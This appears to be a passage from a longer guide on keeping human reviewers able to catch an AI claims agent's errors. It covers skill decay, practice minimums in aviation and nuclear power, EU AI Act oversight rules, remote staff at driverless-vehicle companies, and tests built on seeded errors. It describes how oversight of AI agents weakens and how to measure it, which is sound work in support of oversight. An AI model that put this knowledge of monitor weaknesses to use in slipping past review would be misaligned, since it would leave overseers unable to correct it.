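Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, compares the school trial with the study of support staff. He suggests that people learn when they have to act on the advice and then find out how well it worked. He acknowledges that this is only a hypothesis, but it fits the other studies too. A trainee doctor has to judge each mark on the screen, and a developer who asks only about concepts still has to write the code, run it and see it fail. But a pupil who copies an answer finishes the exercise without trying to solve it.

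By this standard, checking an agent's settlements is a poor way to learn. The agent has already made the decision, and the trainee only has to accept or reject it. If a trainee approves the $9,400 for the burst pipe, nothing reveals the mistake at the time, and perhaps nothing ever will. Each of the insurer's reviewers sees about 41 claims a day, of which about two are wrong. A trainee who catches one of these and misses the other will learn only from the one they caught.

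Each reviewer sees 17 or 18 unusual claims a day, so the job offers plenty of examples. The agent gets most of these claims right, and a trainee who worked out why could learn a lot, as the developers who asked for explanations seem to have done.

But a trainee who learns from the agent will also learn its mistakes. If the agent has always paid for commercial ovens under household policies, a newcomer has no reason to find that odd. An experienced adjuster notices the ovens because she learned about kitchens and policies before the company used the agent. None of these studies tested whether newcomers pick up a tool's errors this way, but this may be the most serious risk for a company that hires them to catch those errors.

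### Fewer junior jobs

The insurer could avoid the problem by hiring adjusters who learned the work elsewhere, as long as other companies still train them. Payroll data give some reason to doubt that other companies will. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million US workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect.

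Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

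Most of the shortfall came from companies hiring fewer young people, rather than from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI to support their own work. Young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from books and written procedures, while experienced people gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice. One would expect this pattern if companies were keeping their experts and training fewer successors.

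The data don't establish that AI is the cause. The three economists' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), notes that some of the gap opened before generative AI was widely used. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology companies or account for remote work and rising interest rates, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet tell how much.

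Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall in young workers, reviewers would not necessarily be in short supply. Payroll records don't measure skill. A 23-year-old who spends all day approving an agent's settlements is recorded as employed but may be learning little, while a company that hires fewer trainees could teach each of them better. Companies that use agents also need fewer experts. Settling 10,000 claims a day by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take more than 300 adjusters, while the insurer now has to replace only two reviewers a year.

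The insurer could choose its 20 reviewers from those 300 adjusters, but a company without adjusters has nobody to promote. At first it can easily hire people whom other insurers no longer need. If most insurers do the same, each can save the cost of training while the supply lasts, but when they start to need new experts, the people who could have trained them will be retiring.

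## Keeping enough skill in reserve

The insurer pays for practice and training every week, but it may go months without needing the skill they preserve. How much skill it should keep depends on what else would catch the agent's errors. Suppose it buys a checker that warns reviewers about likely mistakes in each settlement. The checker works well until the insurer rewrites its policies and the warnings stop making sense. The insurer switches the checker off for a month while the agent keeps settling claims, so the reviewers have to spot errors unaided.

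### Why a better checker can leave less skill

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, modelled how much skill an organisation would choose to keep in this situation:

1. Three things help people detect an error: basic evidence that anyone could use, their own skill, and the checker. The model measures each by what it adds to the square of d′, the sensitivity index, because independent sources of evidence simply add up on that scale.
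2. Skill fades by 15% per period, which could be a month or a quarter. The organisation can replace it through training, or by having people do some routine work themselves, which costs output.
3. The checker works for about 33 periods on average, then supplies nothing for about eight.
4. The organisation knows all this. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including the harm from errors that nobody catches.

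Basic evidence contributes 0.25, so d′² = 0.25 + skill + checker. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hit rate is the share of a bell curve that lies below d′ − 1.645. The formula gives these hit rates for people with one or two units of skill:

| | No checker | Weak checker (2.25) | Strong checker (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill of 1 | 30% | 59% | 99.4% |
| Skill of 2 | 44% | 68% | 99.6% |

The second unit of skill adds 14 percentage points without a checker, 9 with the weak one and only 0.2 with the strong one. An organisation with the strong checker gets almost nothing for its training money while the checker works, so it trains less. Gan and Gan simulated organisations with three checkers, each at the end of a long period without failures:

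| Checker | Skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker has given up practice on routine work and kept a little training. When the checker fails, its people catch 21.5% of errors, not much better than the 12.6% that people without special training would catch. The organisation starts rebuilding skill at once, and after ten periods it is only 6 points behind the organisation with the weak checker.

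The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm. Over the long run it misses fewer errors than the one with the weak checker (8.8% compared with 15.0%), but during outages it misses more (41.3% compared with 23.0%). A company that can pass some of the harm on to others keeps even less skill. With the medium checker, a company that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears it all. This could easily apply to an insurer, which may lose nothing by underpaying a family that doesn't complain.

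These results are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate at which skill fades and the pattern of outages for illustration. The model also assumes that human skill is useful even while the checker works. If people mattered only during outages, a better checker would not make their skill less valuable. Some tools even make an expert's interpretation more valuable. The result can also reverse for weak checkers if the organisation's limit on false alarms is below about 2.3%.

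Other assumptions make the model too optimistic for the insurer. In the model, everyone notices immediately when the checker fails, reviewers make full use of its warnings while it works, and errors are no more common during an outage. But the new policy wording that disabled the insurer's checker would probably confuse its agent too, so errors would rise. The mechanism is plausible, but the 21.5% figure is not a forecast for any real team.

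### How large the reserve has to be

An organisation that waits for a failure before it retrains people has to rely on the skill it already has until the training takes effect. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to take effect. If it starts with 1, it has 0.90 in the second period, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To have 1 left in the fourth period, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372.

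In general, the reserve is the required level divided by *q*^(*L* − 1), where *q* is the share of skill that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before training counts. The insurer needs a smaller reserve if the checker comes back sooner, or if working without it keeps reviewers in practice. Otherwise, by Gan and Gan's formula, reviewers must catch about 85% of errors in the first period to still catch 75% in the fourth.

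The same arithmetic applies to the number of reviewers. If a tenth of them leave each year and a new adjuster takes five years to train, an insurer that stops training needs about 31 reviewers now to have 20 in four years. If two trainees qualify every year, it needs only the 20, but it will also have to pay for about ten trainees at any time.

The insurer could also set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch during any outage, instead of minimising its average costs. In the simulation, a 50% minimum adds nothing to the costs of organisations with the weak or medium checker, because they already keep enough skill, but it raises costs by about 15% for those with the strong one. Setting a minimum doesn't require an estimate of how often the checker will fail, which the insurer could hardly make from a single past outage.

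### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

A *practice floor* is a required minimum of recent hands-on work for anyone who may have to take over. US nuclear power and aviation both have one.

*Conditions of licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction before returning, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures. The plant must also certify that the operator's qualifications are current. The supervised hours therefore restore the operator's knowledge of the plant's present condition as well as their skill.

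Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the shifts count only if the operator fills a crew position that requires a licence. But an uneventful shift counts as much as one with an emergency. Operators practise for emergencies in a separate programme. Each year, according to Gan and Gan, they rehearse specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary, and take an operating test.

*Pilot qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an airline pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. Takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator count if the crew flies them as it would in normal flight. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot, who can demand more before certifying the pilot as proficient. At least one of the supervised takeoffs must include a simulated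 failure of the most critical engine, so the returning pilot has to handle an unusual case as well as routine ones.

Some pilots meet the rule mainly in simulators. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes this as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights, who take over while other pilots rest.

These minimums show how to write a rule, but they are weak evidence that a particular amount of practice is enough. The long-haul captains whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested had been landing at more than three times the US minimum rate, and a quarter of them still strayed outside the limits for a licence test. The rule for reactor operators may also change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) lists the licensing rules among those that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is revising, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul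 Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the commission's proposal would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff".

A minimum practice requirement has to specify whose work counts. *Pilot qualifications*, the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for captains at smaller commercial operators, counts only takeoffs and landings that the captain made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". If the insurer counted hours at work, its reviewers could meet the minimum without ever settling a claim themselves. The insurer should count only claims that a reviewer settled before seeing the agent's answer.

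Keeping skill in reserve also requires records of how often people practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government audit found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots were doing so, as Gan and Gan recount.

### Ways to practise

#### Live work without the agent

The most direct way to stay in practice is to do the real job. The studies of pilots suggest that this works, though their evidence is only correlational. A claims reviewer could settle a live case without seeing the agent's answer, then compare the two answers. A second reviewer would examine any large differences, because the agent's answer can't be assumed correct.

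Live work includes whatever has changed recently, such as a new policy wording or a new kind of solar panel. But house bakeries are so rare that a reviewer could practise for years without seeing one. A rusty reviewer could also make mistakes on live work that harm customers, so the insurer should compare the two answers before it pays.

#### Simulation

Simulation solves the problem of rare cases because the insurer can choose which cases reviewers practice on. Reviewers could settle old claims with known outcomes, including every home business claim from the past ten years, and learn within minutes what they missed. The best evidence for simulation comes from medical training. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills.

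Those mostly concerned learning a skill, whereas the insurer's present reviewers need to retain one. Simulation can also leave people able to recognise only the cases they practised, as may have happened to the copilots of Air France flight 447. An old claim is easier to review than a live one if someone has already gathered the relevant documents, so reviewers should get the original file, including the irrelevant papers.

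#### Rotation

Reviewers could instead alternate between periods of checking the agent and settling claims by hand. This would give them longer stretches of unaided work and some relief from monotony. The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether alternating preserves skill, since the doctors in Poland and Japan all alternated in this way but detection fell only in Poland.

Rotation also requires a place where people still do the work by hand. A large insurer might keep one branch that settles all its claims this way, but a company that has given all this work to its agent would have to return some of it to people. The insurer may also change the agent while someone is spending three months at the branch, and the weaknesses they knew about may be gone when they return.

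#### Past failures

Studying past failures takes few resources and teaches reviewers about both the agent and insurance. But there is little evidence that it preserves skill, and some of that evidence is discouraging. Training on puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues, and Bainbridge expected little from classroom lessons without practice.

The insurer can avoid some of this by having reviewers work on a failed claim before telling them what was wrong with it. It should also include claims that the agent settled correctly, because reviewers who know that every file contains an error don't have to decide whether to object.

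According to a 2020 review summarised by Gan and Gan, how well people keep their competence in safety-critical jobs depends on their initial training, on practice or refreshers, and on the complexity of the task. A veteran adjuster may therefore need only occasional live work, while a newcomer needs many more cases, with feedback on each. An insurer could reasonably give both groups mostly live unusual claims, plus old failures to cover the rarest types and a few ordinary claims so that reviewers remember what normal looks like.

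### Measures for people who oversee agents

Practice is one of more than twenty measures that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi collect in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and that developers and employers should design against this from the start. The paper doesn't test its proposals, but other researchers have tested some of them or something close:

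| Group | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view first, choose whether to see the agent's answer, or explain what an approval rests on | Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this kind reduced overreliance, but people liked the most effective ones least |
| Design of decisions | Limits on what the agent may do alone, review of related actions as a batch, automatic checks | Anthropic's checker stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did |
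| Monitoring of reviewers | Tracking review times and objections, planting known errors | Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped people find real ones, mainly of the planted kind |
| Training and exercises | Regular unaided work, practice in sceptical reading, learning to notice one's own fatigue | Recent practice predicted pilots' precision, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training does not prevent automation bias |
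| Workload | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which suggests that breaks could help but does not test them |
| Design of the role | Expert reviewers, nobody who gains from an approval, no targets for volume | Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI grades better than inexperienced ones |

Most of this evidence concerns how well people catch errors in the short term. Of the measures in the table, only unaided work is aimed directly at keeping skill over the years, and the evidence for it is a correlation among pilots. An insurer that adopted all the other measures might have alert, well-rested reviewers but find that they could no longer settle a claim on their own.

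Two of the monitoring measures are new proposals. The first tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since those who no longer ask have probably stopped reviewing. The second checks whether the agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge people's performance. Monitoring can also make the measurements less reliable. If the insurer treats short reviews as a warning sign, reviewers can leave a claim open on the screen while they do something else.

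The paper also warns that poor reviewing can make an agent worse. If tired reviewers approve payments for commercial ovens under household policies, and the insurer then trains its agent on the approved settlements, the agent will learn to make more of these payments. The insurer should train the agent only on claims that somebody has checked independently.

### What practice would cost the insurer

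If each of the 20 reviewers settles ten unusual claims a week without the agent, at 20 minutes each, the practice takes about 67 hours a week. A six-minute review costs $8, so reviewer time costs $80 an hour and the practice costs about $5,300 a week.

The unusual claims that the flag sends to reviewers contain 42 errors a day, or 210 in a five-day week. At $2,000 an error, each percentage point of hit rate is worth $4,200 a week. The practice pays for itself if it keeps the hit rate about 1.3 points higher than it would be without practice, or about 1.6 points higher if reviewers correct only 80% of the errors they catch.

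A fall as large as the one in Poland would be 16 points, so the practice would pay for itself if it prevented only about a twelfth of that loss. The insurer could lower the cost further by choosing practice claims from those that reviewers would have checked anyway. Settling them by hand would replace 200 six-minute reviews and bring the net cost down to about $3,700.

Nobody has measured how many points ten claims a week would preserve. The calculation shows that even a small effect would be enough, so practice is probably worthwhile while the agent still gets 12% of unusual claims wrong. The insurer could test this by giving half its reviewers ten claims a week and the other half two, then comparing their unaided performance after a year. With ten people in each group, the test would detect only a large difference.

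Time may be harder to find than money. After reviewing claims and looking into their own objections, the reviewers together have about 24 spare hours a day, and practice takes 13 of them. Practice is the easiest work to postpone on a busy day, so the insurer should set the minimum per month or quarter, as the reactor rule does. It should also require anyone who misses the minimum to settle some claims under supervision before taking over another.

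### When other protection works better

Gan and Gan accept that an organisation can keep little or no human skill in reserve if something else would protect it in time. The alternatives can be cheaper than years of practice, but each works only under certain conditions.

**A second checker.** Even a mediocre second checker can greatly increase the share of errors caught by a team that has lost its skill. By the model's formula, the organisation that catches 21.5% of errors when its strong checker fails would catch 53% if it had a backup that catches only 44% by itself. The backup's skill also doesn't fade when it isn't used.

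This works only if the two checkers fail at different times and miss different errors. If both rely on the same outdated copy of the policy, the new wording will make them fail together. Kaddour and colleagues found that using models from different companies does not guarantee independence. The insurer would have to run both checkers on claims where it knows the right answer and count how often they get the same claims wrong.

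**Pausing the service.** An organisation that can stop safely doesn't need people who can take over immediately. Pausing suits short outages and work that can wait. Most claims can wait a day, and the insurer could pause only the types that the new wording affects, while still paying for emergency repairs and hotel rooms.

Pausing reduces the need for speed more than the need for skill, because in a long outage people eventually have to do the work. Settling 500 unusual claims a day by hand, at 20 minutes each, takes 167 hours, slightly more than the 160 hours a day that all the reviewers have together. They could nearly keep up, but only if they did nothing else and still knew how to settle the claims.

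Reviewers who object more readily catch more errors without becoming more skilled, but they also raise more false alarms. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors the weakest team catches at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6%. Catching 90% of errors without a checker requires a skill of 8.31 at a 5% false-alarm rate and 4.26 at 20%.

Someone still has to look into the extra objections. If the insurer's reviewers had a hit rate of 50.6% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would object to about 178 settlements a day. Looking into them at 45 minutes each would take 134 hours, but only 77.5 hours remain after the reviews. This approach works best for an outage of a few days, when the insurer can hold the doubtful claims until the checker is back. It also does little to catch errors that nobody finds suspicious.

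On ordinary days, the insurer may gain much more from improving its agent than from training its people. If a new model got 11% of unusual claims wrong instead of 12%, it would prevent five errors a day. Reviewers would already have caught about half of those, so the insurer would save about $24,000 a week, more than four times what the practice costs. Models are also improving quickly, and a new one might cut the error rate by far more than one percentage point.

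Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to lay off the reviewers today, but it is weaker against an insurer that wants to spend less on practice as its agent improves, because the insurer would see the improvement in its own error figures.

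If the error rate on unusual claims fell to 1%, the flag would send reviewers only three or four claims a day that the agent got wrong. Practice would then have to preserve about 15 points of hit rate to be worthwhile. The errors reviewers catch in an ordinary week would make that hard to justify, so the insurer would be maintaining their skill mainly for the month when a new policy wording leads both the agent and its checker to make mistakes. The insurer can reasonably drop most of the practice if it can pause the affected claims that month or hire adjusters who still settle such claims by hand. Otherwise, it has to keep up the practice through all the months when nothing goes wrong.

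## Qualifying reviewers and testing that oversight works

An insurer that keeps its reviewers in practice still has to find out whether they can catch the agent's errors. Auditors and customers may want to know too, and European Union law will eventually require competent human oversight for some AI systems.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets special rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those in medical devices or those that sort job applications. Two of its articles concern oversight. One of them, Article 14, requires the company that develops a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias.

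According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think using it may create a risk. The need for authority is easy to overlook. A reviewer who can see that the $9,400 settlement for the bakery is wrong, but needs a manager's permission to hold the payment, doesn't have enough authority.

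Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An insurer that replaces its agent's model every few months may not qualify for the exemption, because a new model could count as a significant design change.

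Companies already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but the same regulation explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it.

The insurer's agent may not be high-risk, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not settling claims on houses and cars. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still gives routing insurance claims as an example of a use that calls for a documented decision. Employing reviewers doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk category. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

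The two articles set no hit rate, minimum amount of practice or test. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they could manage without an automated component. The European Commission has to publish guidelines on both articles, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. Meanwhile, according to IAPP, companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Even if the chart shows who is responsible for catching the bakery error, it doesn't show whether that person would catch it.

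### How driverless-vehicle companies qualify their staff

Companies that run driverless cars and trucks have had to decide for themselves what their remote workers need to know. Seven of them described their arrangements in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. Five gave a fair amount of detail:

| Company | Before live work | Checks afterwards | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments | Performance metrics, recorded sessions | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
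| May Mobility | Knowledge and simulator tests with a standard scoring guide, then supervised work with live vehicles | Observation by managers, screen recordings | 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | About 60 days of training | Completed requests, response times | Not given |
| Tesla | Evaluation by a team lead, simulated cases, second evaluation | Random audits of help requests | About 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row |
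| Waymo | A certification test for each type of request | Audits of sampled events, recertification every six months | Shifts such as 5 AM to 2 PM |

Every company except Motional mentions a driving licence. Tesla requires workers to have held one for at least three years, and Waymo wants a clean driving record of at least five years. A licence is a weak qualification because it shows that someone knows the rules of the road, but not that they can interpret a camera feed in a few seconds. Waymo also tests colour vision and spatial recognition.

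An insurer could copy several of these arrangements. Waymo's software sends each request only to a worker certified for that type, and workers can't change their own certification. The insurer could do the same with household, motor and commercial claims, so that a motor specialist never receives the bakery's claim just because they are available. Waymo's training includes simulations that replay real events. When May Mobility finds a session that a worker could have handled better, it turns the event into a training simulation. If an audit reveals a gap in a worker's knowledge, Tesla takes them off live requests and coaches them.

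Certification has limits, though. The worker who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin had presumably passed the test for that type of question. Tests also go out of date as the system improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote requests involved unusual stationary obstacles, but only about 6% do now. A test based on the 2022 requests would mostly cover a problem that workers now rarely see.

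The letters contain little evidence of how well any of this works. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) found that every company refused to disclose how often its workers intervene. Waymo and May Mobility also kept confidential any details of incidents to which remote help had contributed. None of the letters gives a pass mark, the share of trainees who fail, or the share of live answers that turned out to be wrong. Waymo argues that competitors would learn too much from its figures. That may be a fair reason to leave the figures out of a public letter, but not to withhold them from an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality.

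### Testing reviewers with known errors

The insurer can measure its reviewers' skill by giving them cases to which it already knows the answers. Gan and Gan propose a procedure for this, which they present as a set of questions to test rather than a validated standard. For the insurer and its checker, it might look like this:

1. *Define the error and the target.* The insurer might want reviewers to catch 75% of payments made under the wrong policy, with false alarms on no more than 5% of correct settlements, even when the checker is off. "Reviewers should catch serious errors" is too vague to test.
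2. *Build the cases.* Experts verify a set of claims that the reviewers have never seen. They leave half of them alone as clean controls and plant a *seeded error*, a known mistake of the chosen type, in each of the others. The claims should resemble those that would arrive during an outage. If new policy wording is what would disable the checker, the test needs claims under new wording.
3. *Test people with and without the checker.* Reviewers see the agent's settlement both times, but the checker's warnings only once. They need different claims each time so that they can't rely on memory.
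4. *Score false alarms as well as hits.*
5. *Test the checker alone.* The insurer runs the checker on the same claims with no person involved.
6. *Time the response.* An objection at 5:10 PM is useless if the payment went out at 5.
7. *Repeat the test* with new claims after six months or a year, and record how much practice and training each reviewer had in between.

Gan and Gan's procedure covers only detection, so the insurer should also have reviewers settle some of the faulty claims correctly.

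#### What the checker adds

Step 5 helps explain the results of step 3. By adding the d′² of its reviewers to that of its checker, as in Gan and Gan's model, the insurer can work out how well the two should do together, and compare that with how well they actually do. Suppose the tests give these results, all at a 5% false-alarm rate:

| | Hit rate | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 75% | 2.32 | 5.4 |
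| Checker alone | 64% | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| Both together, in theory | 92% | 3.06 | 9.4 |
| Both together, as tested | 88% | 2.82 | 8.0 |

The checker improves the reviewers' results, but by less than it could. Reviewers may be missing some of the same errors as the checker, or they may have stopped looking closely at settlements it passes. If the checker gives only a pass or fail, the lack of detail may explain part of the gap. The insurer could look at claims that reviewers got right without the checker and see whether they get similar ones wrong when the checker is on and gives no warning, which would suggest automation bias.

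Repeating step 5 on current claims can also reveal that the checker has failed unnoticed. If its own d′ drops from 2.0 to 1.2 after a change in policy wording, it no longer detects some errors, even though it still runs and produces warnings.

### Telling a real decline from chance

Suppose a reviewer's hit rate falls from 75% one January to 60% the next, while her false-alarm rate stays at 5%. Her d′ falls from 2.32 to 1.90. This drop would show that she had got worse if skill were the only thing that could affect the score.

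But each score depends partly on which claims she got. With 100 seeded errors and 100 clean claims, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.35 (the square root of 0.25² + 0.25²), so a fall of 0.42 is only 1.2 standard errors. A reviewer whose skill had not changed would show a fall at least that large in about one of every nine pairs of tests.

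Testing ten reviewers gives a much clearer answer. If their average d′ falls by the same 0.42, the standard error of that average is 0.35 divided by the square root of 10, or about 0.11. Chance would produce such a fall less than one time in 10,000. This assumes that each reviewer gets separate claims. If all ten get the same set and it happens to be hard, all their scores fall together, and averaging them doesn't remove the error.

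Most of the uncertainty in d′ comes from the clean claims, because false alarms are so few. A reviewer who catches 75 of 100 errors gets a d′ of 2.56 with three false alarms but only 2.15 with seven. Using 400 clean claims instead of 100 would cut the standard error from 0.25 to about 0.17, but it would take each reviewer 30 more hours. It therefore makes sense mainly for a small team that can't average over many people.

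At six minutes a claim, testing ten reviewers on 200 claims each takes 200 hours and costs $16,000. Verifying the 2,000 claims beforehand costs at least another $16,000. But if the whole team's hit rate has fallen from 75% to 60%, the insurer is losing about $13,000 a day, so a $32,000 test pays for itself if it ends that loss three days sooner. Finding the time is harder, because the team has only about 11 spare hours a day after reviews and practice, so the insurer would have to spread the test over nearly four weeks.

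The same scores give a rough idea of how fast skill fades. On Gan and Gan's scale of skill, which is d′² minus 0.25 for basic evidence, the ten reviewers fell from 5.13 to 3.35 in a year, keeping 65% of their skill. If they lost the same share again, their hit rate would be about 47% by the following January. If they practised during the year, their underlying loss was faster and practice offset part of it. With several rounds of tests and good records of how much each reviewer practised, the insurer could estimate the two effects separately. Small losses over a month or a quarter would be impossible to distinguish from random variation in the scores.

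#### Announced and hidden tests

A reviewer who knows she is being tested will probably try harder than usual. Half the claims in the test also contain errors, compared with one in 19 in her normal work, which probably raises the share of errors she catches. An announced test therefore gives a fair idea of what reviewers can do, but probably overstates how well they perform in their normal work.

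To measure that, the insurer can plant claims containing errors in the live work. One planted claim per reviewer per day would cost $160 a day and give 100 results a week, enough to estimate the share of errors the whole team catches to within about 8 or 9 percentage points. If reviewers catch 75% of errors in announced tests but only 55% of similar ones in the queue, they still have the skill but aren't fully using it. The planted claims should be copies of already settled claims, so that no customer has to wait. The payment system must also block them whatever the reviewer decides, so that the insurer doesn't pay out on a test claim.

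### Warning signs in ordinary records

Tests are occasional, so it is tempting to rely on figures that the insurer collects anyway. Those figures can show that something has changed, but each has an innocent explanation:

| Change | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews take less time | Reviewers are skimming | They have become quicker, or the screen is better | Hit rate on hidden seeded errors |
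| Reviewers object less often | They approve out of habit | The agent makes fewer errors | The agent's error rate in a random sample |
| Reviewers agree with each other more | They all follow the agent | Training has made their standards more consistent | Second reviews without the agent's answer |
| Reviews get shorter late in the day | Reviewers are tired | Simpler claims arrive later | Compare claims of the same type |

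A fall in disagreement is especially hard to interpret. The insurer's reviewers now object to about 71 of the 825 settlements they see each day. If a new model halves the agent's errors, they will object to about 56. If the agent stays the same but the reviewers become less willing to object, so that their hit rate drops to 60% and their false-alarm rate to 4%, they will object to about 57. A manager who saw only the number of objections couldn't tell whether the agent was making fewer errors or the reviewers were missing more of them.

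The share of objections that prove correct can mislead too. It stays at about 45% when reviewers become less willing to object, but falls to 29% when the agent improves, because there are fewer real errors to find. Someone might mistake that fall for a decline in the reviewers' performance. The insurer can check whether the agent has improved by using the small random sample it already judges each week, which measures the agent's errors whether or not reviewers object to them.

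Speed is an even weaker sign of how carefully workers looked when it is also a target, as it is for remote workers at Waymo and Motional. Quick answers matter when a car is blocking a road, but workers who know the company measures their speed have a reason to be fast.

### Problems with testing and monitoring

Seeded errors may not resemble real ones. Gan and Gan acknowledge that a test measures only how well people detect the types of error that somebody thought to plant. If nobody at the insurer has thought of home bakeries, the test won't include one, so a team could score 90% and still miss a home bakery's ovens in a real case.

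Planted errors can also be too easy. If someone changes a payment from $3,100 to $9,400 but leaves the agent's explanation unchanged, the two no longer match, and a reviewer can spot the error without knowing anything about insurance. It would be better to remove the business policy from a copy of the file, let the agent settle the claim, and then put the policy back, so that the wrong settlement comes with the agent's own fluent justification. The test should also include errors the agent really made, such as the 36 that the insurer's experts found among 300 unusual claims, as long as the reviewers being tested have never seen them.

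Staff also learn the test. They talk to each other, recognise old claims and work out which types of error the insurer tends to plant, so their scores rise without any gain in skill. Using new claims in every round helps, as does changing the mix of errors without announcing it. If reviewers suddenly get better at catching the planted types but not the errors that customers or auditors find later, that suggests they have learned the test.

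Driverless-vehicle companies already use the kind of surveillance that worries Mitchell and colleagues. May Mobility records its remote workers' screens throughout their shifts, and Tesla uses software meant to detect inattention. An insurer could do both with its reviewers. Data Protection Report gives performance management as an example of a high-risk purpose, so if the insurer used AI to rate its reviewers, that tool might be high-risk under EU law even if the claims agent was not. Article 26 would then require the insurer to inform the reviewers and their representatives before using it.

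How a company uses the results affects how people behave. Waymo withdraws a worker's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. That is understandable when a wrong answer can send a car past a school bus, but a claims reviewer who fears losing certification might object to every settlement that looks slightly odd. Aurora promises not to retaliate against workers who report fatigue or safety concerns, which gives them less reason to hide problems.

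Individual scores are also too imprecise to rank reviewers. If all 20 reviewers were equally good, with a true d′ of 2.32, the lowest score after one test of 200 claims each would typically be about 1.85 and the highest about 2.79. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the lowest scorer would appear to catch 58% of errors and the highest 87%, entirely by chance. The insurer should judge its oversight by the team's results and use individual scores mainly to decide who needs more practice. It should remove someone from reviewing only after repeated poor results.

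### Evidence an auditor should ask for

An audit can confirm that a company follows its procedures without establishing that the procedures work. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, including a visit of several days to one of its centres. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that its policies and practices follow an industry guide, but Waymo's account includes no figure for how often workers answer correctly.

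An auditor who wants to know whether the insurer's reviewers can catch and correct the agent's errors should ask for:

1. **A written target.** It should name the types of error, the hit rate, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and the time limit.
2. **The agent's error rate for each type of claim,** from a random sample that experts judged after the last change to the model, the tools or the policy wording.
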